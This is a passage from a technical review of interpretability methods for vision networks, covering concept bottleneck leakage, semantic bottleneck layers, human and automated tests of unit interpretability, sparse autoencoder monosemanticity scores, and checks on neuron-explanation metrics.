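Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and probe accuracy by 29 points, so most of the extra information comes from the wider image. The smallest patches are less informative because a 9-pixel patch is too small to show a shape or pattern, and the detectors get worse. Training the 33-pixel network jointly on species and concepts raised its probe accuracy to 55.0% and lowered its concept accuracy to 70.6%.

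The local detectors may still respond to the wrong parts, even though their 42.8% is close to the reference of 37.5%. Their concept accuracy of 90.4% is still higher than the 82% rate at which the labels match the photographs. When Saralajew and colleagues located each score's peak, it fell near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, so the network used it to predict the other concepts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but tails and legs stayed below 10%.

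They also blurred the part each concept refers to. In the 33-pixel network, concept scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. Most of the drop came from the head, where scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts. In the embedding model, scores fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than with a random blur. Yet the blur changed that model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a reader could not have told why from the concept scores.

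### Giving concept models maps

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a concept bottleneck the maps that semantic bottlenecks have had since 2019. As in an SSB, a 1×1 convolution turns the network's features into one map per concept. A cross-attention module, which learns how to weight two inputs against each other, combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept scores. The class prediction is a weighted sum of these scores, and applying the same weights to the maps shows which regions support the class. Training uses losses for classes and concepts, plus an entropy penalty at each location, much like the one Losch and colleagues tried for the USB.

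The main test used RIVAL-10, about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with outlines for 18 attributes. SL-CBM reached 90.2% concept accuracy and 99.1% class accuracy, compared with 85.7% and 98.7% for CSS, the better of the two earlier models tested. Zhang and colleagues write that SL-CBM also localises concepts better, but their results are mixed. The IoU between concept maps and outlines was 16.2% for SL-CBM and 17.1% for CSS. SL-CBM led, by 44.6% to 39.3%, only on a variant that divides the overlap by the area of the map alone and so doesn't count the parts of a concept that the map misses. The earlier models didn't produce concept maps, so Zhang and colleagues generated maps for them with a saliency method.

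On CUB, SL-CBM had 83.7% concept accuracy and 60.9% class accuracy, and it was the only one of the three models that improved when Zhang and colleagues replaced its concept predictions with true values. This is better evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after. The maps don't guarantee this, because the concept scores depend partly on the summary of the whole image, and each location's features may already include information from elsewhere, so a map can be high on the tail because the network recognised the head.

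### The remedies and their costs

Passing on only "present" or "absent" for each concept can stop the leak, but with enough concepts, these thresholded values can leak too. In the car and bus example, thresholding removes the leak completely. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design, where thresholding brought accuracy back down to about 50%. But eight yes-or-no channels have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and CUB models have 112 channels. This is why the probe in the audit still reached 68.5% after thresholding. Mahinpei and colleagues had found in 2021 that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect.

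When the concepts are insufficient, thresholding them lowers accuracy about as much as a penalty does. In the comparison by Almudévar and colleagues, a model built on thresholded concepts scored 24.2% on MPI3D, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary bottleneck, and 75.5% on CUB, compared with 77.6%.

Better labels address the cause of poor locality more directly. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 generated pictures of three playing cards each, with the 52 cards as concepts and poker hands as classes. When every picture was labelled accurately and the cards appeared in many different combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the correct card, although the model wasn't given the cards' locations in training. In another version, every hand of a given type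 had the same three cards. The two, three and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart, and its saliency mostly fell in the wrong places. Its concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than in the first version.

Raman and colleagues also proved that a detector can predict a concept accurately from other concepts that are correlated strongly enough with it. They found that training on more combinations of concepts made detectors more consistent, but annotation is expensive. Vision-language models, which match images with text, can produce labels cheaply, but Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts. They measured leakage by ordering the concepts from least to most correlated with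 the class and training classifiers on the first few, once with true labels and once with the model's scores. Scores for concepts nearly irrelevant to the class should be almost useless for predicting it, so any advantage over the true labels indicates leakage. Across three datasets, concepts that were predicted accurately did not reliably do well on measures such as this.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the aim of removing leakage. Concept lists are almost never complete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, and few people would use it. The model should instead keep the extra information separate from the part of the representation that a user corrects. The proposed method adds a loss that penalizes wrong class predictions after every concept has been set to its true value, which teaches the model to rely on corrected concepts and to keep the remaining information elsewhere.

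On CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed channels and this loss reached 73.3%, while an independent bottleneck without the extra channels reached 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For the average species, 4.3 of the five channels with the largest weights were the same in both models, nearly as many as between two training runs of the independent bottleneck. Without the loss, only 2.0 were the same.

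This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a model meant to be accurate and correctable, but a weaker one if the aim is to understand the model. The difference of 25.7 points means that on at least a quarter of the photographs, the larger model was right and the model limited to named concepts was wrong. For those photographs, the 22 concepts probably explain little of the decision, however large their weights. An SSB also has no separate place for additional information, so if its later layers need more than the 70 concepts provide, the 70 named channels have to carry it.

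### What a high alignment score would rule out

Alignment scores are stricter than concept accuracy in that they depend on where in the image a channel is high. The bird models could predict a tail that wasn't visible because their labels described the species. Pixel labels describe the individual image, so a "car wheel" channel scores poorly if it is high wherever the network detects a car, including on the doors and roof. A channel with an alignment mIoU of 0.9 would also pass the audit's localisation test, since its map must lie mostly on the right part.

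A channel whose output overlaps well with a part could still fail when someone hides that part, because the evidence for the output may come from elsewhere in the image. Both street-scene networks combine information from large areas of the image, so a detector could locate a car's wheels from its body and position on the road. If the output stayed high after someone painted over the wheels, the "wheel" channel would be signalling to later layers that a wheel should be there, not that one is visible. The AUiC can't distinguish this from detecting a wheel, because cars in the labelled images nearly always have wheels.

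A high AUiC also doesn't rule out leakage. Suppose a channel outputs 5 on car wheels, 7 on bus wheels and 0 everywhere else. Any threshold between 0 and 5 gives a perfect wheel mask, so the channel contributes the maximum of 1 to the AUiC, but later layers can use its output to distinguish cars from buses. The stability score would only partly reflect this leakage. If bus wheels make up 5% of all wheel pixels, the channel's stability is about 0.73, far higher than that of any real SSB. Nobody appears to have run a leakage probe on an SSB. Segmentation mIoU dropped sharply when Losch and colleagues put a softmax after the SSB, which is at least consistent with leakage.

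The 2019 evidence-removal test comes closer to answering the question, because it showed that the later layers needed the building channels to recognise buildings. But the layers might have relied on those channels for information about the buildings' parts, or for anything else the channels contained.

USBs have an advantage here. With a one-hot output, a channel is on or off, so it can't output 5 for cars and 7 for buses. A USB with 12 active channels passes on at most $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6, bits per location. If the same channel is on for a car wheel and a bus wheel, the later layers receive the same input from that location in both cases.

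But the later layers can also use neighbouring locations. A block of 3 by 3 locations with 12 possible values each has $12^9$, or about 5 billion, possible patterns. For instance, a network could switch on its wheel channel at one extra location beside every bus wheel but no car wheel. If a wheel covers 20 locations, the plain IoU on bus wheels would fall only from 1 to 20/21, or about 0.95, and the later layers could infer the class from the shape of the patch. The USB and the later layers train together, so they could learn such a code if it helped with segmentation.

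Information in the arrangement of channels isn't always leakage. A semantic bottleneck is meant to let later layers combine concepts, and wheels below a long row of windows are good evidence for a bus. To separate leakage from this intended use in an SSB, one could train the same later layers on hand-drawn masks of the concepts and measure how much worse they do. This isn't possible for a USB, because its channels have no defined concepts to draw.

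## 2021 to 2026: measuring what people can recognise

An alignment score compares a channel's map with masks that people drew in advance, so it doesn't test whether anyone can make sense of the channel. Other researchers have left out the labels and tested whether a person who has seen images that activate a channel can predict what else will activate it. A detector of vertical rails can do well on such a test even though Broden has no label for them. The test can also identify a channel that passes an overlap threshold but makes no sense to anyone.

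### Picking the right photograph

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies build on. A participant sees nine images that activate a channel very strongly, nine that activate it very weakly, and two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant picks the new photograph that activates the channel strongly, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. For example, if the strong examples show bicycles, trucks and prams, a participant who notices the wheels can easily pick out a new photograph of a wheelbarrow.

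The activation here is the average over the channel's whole map, so the test covers which images activate a channel but not where in those images it responds.

Many researchers study channels by generating an image that activates the channel as strongly as possible. Borowski and colleagues tested how helpful these synthetic examples are. In an experiment with ten participants and channels from GoogLeNet, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. With no examples, they were close to chance. A further experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When people saw only one strong example, their accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

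The 92% is close to a best case because Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so they took the two new photographs from the extremes of the channel's range.

### Larger networks are no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same test to compare nine image classifiers. Larger networks might be expected to do better, because with more units, fewer concepts should have to share one. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit.

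With photographs as examples, the networks all scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them), scored slightly below GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, varied much more, from about 60% to 85%.

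The researchers also made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the examples the same but replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. More worryingly, accuracy then dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, but in a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 others activate it more. The units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably the easy ones in the harder test.

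So people can often recognise what a unit's strongest images have in common without being able to predict how it responds to other images. Fong and Vedaldi had found something similar using labels, when the best single channel for "dog" missed many dogs. The 80% is therefore a limited guide to how well a person can follow a network, because later layers receive moderate activations as well as extreme ones.

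### A program in place of the participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A program that predicted people's choices would be far cheaper.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried a simple automatic method. It picks the new photograph most similar to any one of the nine strong examples, as measured by a separate neural network. Its choices matched people's fairly well for the early layers of a ResNet and less well for later ones.

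They also used the similarity of a unit's top five images as a score, and compared single channels with other directions in an early layer. They found these directions by clustering images with similar activations and taking the centre of each cluster. The directions scored higher than the channels, which the rotation test of Network Dissection had not ruled out. Some advantage was to be expected, because the method starts from images that already have similar activations. The advantage was largest when the researchers defined similarity by colour alone, so part of it may come from directions that only pick out blue or green images.

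A more accurate substitute came in 2024 from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Call the strong and weak examples $E^+$ and $E^-$, and the strong and weak test photographs $q^+$ and $q^-$. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples, according to DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

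$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)] - [s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)]}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices.

Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. The numerator is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.16$, the value used in the paper, $p$ is 0.92. (The printed formula multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing. That must be a slip, because $p$ could then never exceed 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.)

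The MIS correlates strongly with the human scores from 2023, at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single units. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so the human scores are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82 across single units. They also tested the MIS on units nobody had judged yet, showing 236 new participants the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from each of two networks. Participants did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

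The MIS made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider convolutional and linear layers tended to score higher. These were ordinary layers, trained without concept labels or one-hot outputs, so this result doesn't necessarily count against narrow semantic bottlenecks.

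They also followed one ResNet through 100 passes over its training data. The score peaked after the first pass, then fell as accuracy rose. They attribute this to the network first learning simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replacing them with more complex ones. Even before training, the network's units could be predicted better than chance, and they seemed to depend heavily on colour.

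### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to get readable units is to look for better directions in a layer that already exists. A sparse autoencoder is a small model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features, which it picks from a large dictionary. In the simplest version, the features $z$ for a list of activations $v$ are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^T(v-b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^T z + b$$

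where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\hat{v}$ is the attempt to rebuild $v$. Training minimises

$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the features' total activation, which keeps most features at zero. A common alternative, the Top-k autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input.

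A layer with two channels can encode three concepts if they rarely occur together. Suppose its activations are (1, 0) for wheels, (−0.5, 0.87) for glass and (−0.5, −0.87) for brick. With only two channels, the three concepts can't each have their own. An autoencoder with $b = 0$ and three features, with those three pairs as its weights, turns the wheel activations into 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU then sets the negative values to 0, giving 1, 0, 0. Glass gives 0, 1, 0 and brick gives 0, 0, 1. Each concept now has its own feature, although the layer hasn't changed.

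A sparse autoencoder is nearly the opposite of a semantic bottleneck. It usually has more features than the layer has units, and the network still uses its original activations, so its predictions stay the same. But the features may leave out information that later layers use. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders with about 20 active features per image on several layers of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The reconstructions captured between 64% and 79% of the variation in the activations, so understanding every feature would still leave 21% to 36% of it unexplained.

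### The MonoSemanticity score

A feature is "monosemantic" if it responds to one concept only. Pach and colleagues measure this by how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. They rescale the feature's activations to lie between 0 and 1, and a separate image network gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

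$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

so a pair counts in proportion to how strongly both of its images activate the feature. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that is active on only a few images would then score close to zero, whereas the paper reports scores as high as 1.00.)

For example, two photographs of wheels might have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a tree might have a similarity of 0.1 to the first wheel and 0.2 to the second. A feature with activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on the wheels and 0.1 on the tree would score 0.76. If the activations on the second wheel and the tree were swapped, so that the feature responded mainly to the first wheel and the tree, it would score 0.19.

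To check the score against people's judgements, Pach and colleagues showed 71 crowd workers 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one neuron or feature, and the workers chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 or more. This shows that the score captures how uniform a set of images looks. It's a weaker result than the one for the MIS, because the workers didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to a new image.

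The reported gains from sparse autoencoders are large. In CLIP's last layer, the original neurons average 0.01, while autoencoder features average between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the autoencoder's version and size. The best features reach 1.00 in the largest dictionaries, probably because they are active on just a few nearly identical photographs.

However, the 0.01 doesn't show that the original neurons are unreadable. The best and worst neurons in that layer both score 0.01, which would be strange if the score reflected what each responds to. An ordinary neuron is rarely at zero, so after rescaling, most of its activations probably lie in the middle of the range. All pairs of images then get similar weights, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed wheels could easily score 0.01 too. Sparse features avoid this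 because they are zero on most images, so some of the measured gain comes from sparsity itself.

In an exploratory comparison using the MIS, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between autoencoder features and the original layer. The MIS and MonoSemanticity results can both be right, because the MIS uses only images at the extremes of a unit's activation range, while the MonoSemanticity score covers the whole range.

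Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, object that the score depends on the network used to measure similarity. Two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.52 when measured with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, a network trained without labels, so the same features score higher with CLIP. Pach and colleagues' results show the same effect. When they measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, the original neurons in the last layer averaged 0.48 and the autoencoder features 0.54 to 0.62. Scores from different similarity networks are therefore not comparable, and a gain is hard to interpret without knowing which network was used to measure it.

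Filus and Pokuciński's alternative uses no outside network. For each pair of images that activate a feature, it divides the number of autoencoder features active on both images by the number active on at least one, then averages these ratios. The average agrees well with the MonoSemanticity score for autoencoders trained on DINOv3, where the similarity problem is smallest.

Both scores underrate detectors for parts of objects, because they compare whole images. A perfect wheel detector responds to cars, prams and trains, which look different and activate many different features. It would score lower than a detector for one breed of dog, although a person would recognise the wheels at once.

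Class labels offer an independent check, but the dog detector also scores highly on them. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added a penalty to Top-k autoencoders that pushes a feature towards zero wherever it isn't among the $k$ strongest. For a vision transformer trained on class labels, with $k = 32$, the penalty raised the average MonoSemanticity score from 0.35 to 0.47. It also raised the share of a feature's activating images that belonged to its most common class from 24% to 38%. The improvement is therefore not just an artefact of the similarity network, but it may consist mainly of features for whole classes.

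### People can succeed by elimination

The forced-choice test also has a weakness, because participants can score above chance even when they can learn almost nothing from the examples about what a unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a control experiment. It repeated the test for two of the networks from 2023 but replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants should then have been right about half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above chance.

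This is probably because people used the weak examples. If those all show corn and one of the new photographs also shows corn, the participant can correctly choose the other by elimination, without any idea of what activates the unit.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score and conclude that the ranking reverses, since the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. But the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 covers 57.5% of the distance between its baseline and a perfect score, and the transformer covers 56.9%, so by this measure they are practically tied. The control shows that raw scores can't reliably rank networks that are only a few points apart, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

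The MIS must have the same weakness, because its formula also gives a higher score when the weak photograph resembles the weak examples. If both test photographs have a similarity of 0.45 to the strong examples, those examples don't help. But if $q^-$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the weak examples and $q^+$ only 0.30, $p$ is still 0.87. The score's close agreement with people doesn't rule out this weakness, because people take the same shortcut.

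### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong answer to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels, and ViT-S is the smaller of the two. The other four are the general-purpose networks DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all about the size of ViT-B. (SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text.)

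They trained a Top-k autoencoder on the last layer of each network, with ten times as many features as the layer has channels. They then picked 559 ImageNet photographs from different categories and, for each one, tested the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier trained on the network's output. This improves on drawing units at random because it tests features that contribute to a prediction. It also let them cover about 6,000 features in total.

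For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps that show where in each photograph it responds. In the pointing task, they then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on the heatmap value at the click. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a lower value, and $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below the heatmap's average, then

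$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 70% of a feature's pixels are below average, a click on a pixel that ranks above 94% of the others scores 0.9. A network's localizability is the median score times 100.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. "Plausibility" is the CLIP similarity between the description and image crops taken where the feature is most active. Mismatched descriptions and crops have an average similarity of 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

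| Network | Localizability | Same clicks, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (class labels) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (class labels) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

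ViT-B scored higher than the four general-purpose networks on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest localizability and agreement, so confidence is poor evidence that someone has understood a feature.

The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain, because the heatmaps only estimate where a feature is in a photograph. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The large gaps to DINOv2 and SigLIP remained.

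The pointing task may also have a shortcut. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and a person who always clicks on it will do well whenever the features respond to that object. This could favour networks trained on class labels, whose features are likely to respond to the object being classified. Colin and colleagues don't report a version of the task with uninformative examples, the control that exposed the problem with the forced choice. The objection applies less to the describing task, where ViT-B also leads the general-purpose networks.

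### What predicts a network's score

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that correlate with high scores. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with segmentation mIoU on ADE20K, but neither correlation was statistically significant. They concluded that interpretability and performance are unrelated.

Six networks are too few to rule out a relation. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so a fairly strong relation could easily go undetected. Even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility was not significant. The correlation of −0.48 is close to the one of about −0.5 found with the MIS across 835 networks. Together, the two studies fit a moderate tendency for more accurate networks to be harder to interpret at least as well as they fit no relation.

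What did correlate with interpretability was locality, meaning how far a feature's response concentrates on a small part of the image. If $x$ is the list of a heatmap's $n$ values, its locality is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

which is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation. The correlations were 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The paper calls these rank correlations, but 0.99 isn't a possible value for six networks without ties, so they are probably ordinary correlations.

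A compact response is plausibly easier to recognise because it shows a person what to look at, but the evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Colin and colleagues tested many properties on the same six networks, so some of the correlations could have arisen by chance. Localizability and plausibility also depend on heatmaps from the same method as the locality measure. Agreement is scored without heatmaps, but its correlation was only just significant. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activation was and how well people did on it. However, they didn't ask participants to say where a unit responded, and they compared single units rather than whole networks.

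Networks also tended to score higher when their similarities between broad categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, matched people's. Agreement with people's finer judgements, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no detectable relationship with scores.

### Recognisable channels and labelled channels

These tests and the labelled-concept scores can disagree in either direction. In a scene classifier that Zhou and colleagues examined, Network Dissection labelled one channel "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". If the person is right, the channel is easy to recognise and will also respond to blinds and staircases, which no one would expect from the label. The label could still score well in street scenes, because most rows of parallel stripes there may well be crosswalks.

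Conversely, a channel can receive a label and still confuse people. Suppose a channel covers most wheels in a set of street scenes but also responds to scattered patches of shadow, foliage and brick. Its overlap with "wheel" could be well above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Someone looking at its map for a new photograph would see a few wheels among many unrelated patches, and would have trouble predicting the map for the next photograph.

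An early human check on Network Dissection provides little evidence about such cases. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with a channel's most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but that figure covers only channels for which people had already agreed on a description written by a person. The raters also judged a phrase they were given, which is easier than coming up with one or predicting a new response.

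Colin and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for treating a match with labelled concepts as interpretability. But they didn't calculate overlap scores for their own features, so their study can't show how often those scores disagree with human responses. Measuring that would require images with both concept masks and human responses for the same channels.

### Bottleneck layers and people

No published study appears to have run this kind of test on the channels of an SSB or USB. The closest is the 2018 experiment in which Bucher and colleagues had people look for mistakes in the text their bottleneck produced, but reading a sentence is quite different from reading an activation map. So the claim that these layers are easier to inspect still depends on overlap scores and pictures the researchers chose themselves.

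The forced-choice task would work poorly for street scenes because nearly every Cityscapes photograph contains road, buildings and cars, so two photographs may activate a "car" channel about equally. A better task would be pointing, where participants could study a channel's maps for nine street scenes, then mark where they expect the channel to be active in a tenth, with uninformative maps as a control. The study would have to compare the bottleneck's channels with the ordinary layer's best 20 as well as with its average channel.

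USB channels would probably do well, since most people can find the road or the buildings in a photograph. But people might do equally well with the network's final label maps, so the test would need to include those for comparison too. For an SSB, participants could do the task once with each channel's name and once without it. If they marked the right places less often with the name, the name would be misleading them.

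## 2023 to 2026: testing the scores themselves

A score for how well a channel matches a concept is useful only if it drops when the label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this by corrupting the labels. It didn't include alignment mIoU, but the same checks are easy to run on it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Most scores compare two lists of numbers, each with one entry per image or pixel. One list holds a unit's activations, and the other records where the concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng fitted the evaluations from 19 studies, including Network Dissection, into this scheme. Even the forced-choice tests fit, with example photographs in place of a named concept.

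Their introductory example is a unit that responds only to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on the first three. Recall is the share of those active images that show the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's images on which the unit is active. (Anyone who thinks of the unit as a detector for the concept would swap the two names.)

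| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the correct label is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU gives the correct label the single highest score.

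Many human studies show people a unit's strongest images and ask whether a label fits, which effectively measures recall. A rater could accept "animal" for the pet unit without making a mistake. Network Dissection's raters did this kind of task, so some of the labels they accepted may be too broad.

### Deleting and doubling the labels

The two checks generalize this example. The first deletes each of a concept's positive labels with probability one half, making the concept too narrow. The second adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, making it too broad. If the original label was right, the score should fall both times. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng counted any fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it fell for over 90% of units in every test. They used units from vision and language models and simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

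Five of the 18 scores passed, 11 failed and two gave inconclusive results. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
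| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

F1 combines precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU/(1+IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a wheel, doubling the number labeled as wheels makes 10 labels wrong and leaves 9,990 correct, so a perfect wheel detector still has an accuracy of 99.9%. The next table shows how far each score falls for a perfect unit when the number of positive labels doubles.

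| Images with the concept | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.148 | 0.500 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.500 |

IoU doesn't count images where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive, so a concept's rarity doesn't affect the score. This matters for street scenes, where parts such as eyes and feet cover a tiny share of the pixels.

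Random label changes are a crude model of real mistakes, such as confusing "dog" with "animal". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore repeated the checks on one network with real subcategories and supercategories. The same scores passed, although balanced accuracy and AUC detected a real supercategory much more often than a random one.

### Units whose function is known

Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, so the three researchers added a second test. They scored units whose correct label is known, such as a classifier's output units, against every candidate concept. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

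Correlation came first with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Precision reached 0.80, close to IoU, although it had failed the first check. A score with a known bias can evidently still do well when the bias favors few of the candidate labels. The paper acknowledges that output units may differ from the hidden channels people usually want to label.

Correlation probably does better than IoU because IoU needs a threshold, which discards information, and no single threshold suits every unit. The AUiC searches for the best threshold for each channel and concept, so it may avoid part of this disadvantage.

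Cosine similarity has a separate flaw because it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird model reduced cosine similarity's result on the second test to almost nothing. This flaw would rule it out for SSBs, whose average activations are partly arbitrary because the training loss doesn't fix them. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

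### How well labels predict activations

If correlation is the better score, human studies should measure it too. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 100 units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Raters marked which photographs contained the concept named in a unit's label, and the researchers correlated these answers with the unit's activations. Marking every photograph would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers cut this to $0.72 by showing raters mostly photographs that would affect the result and correcting for the uneven selection.

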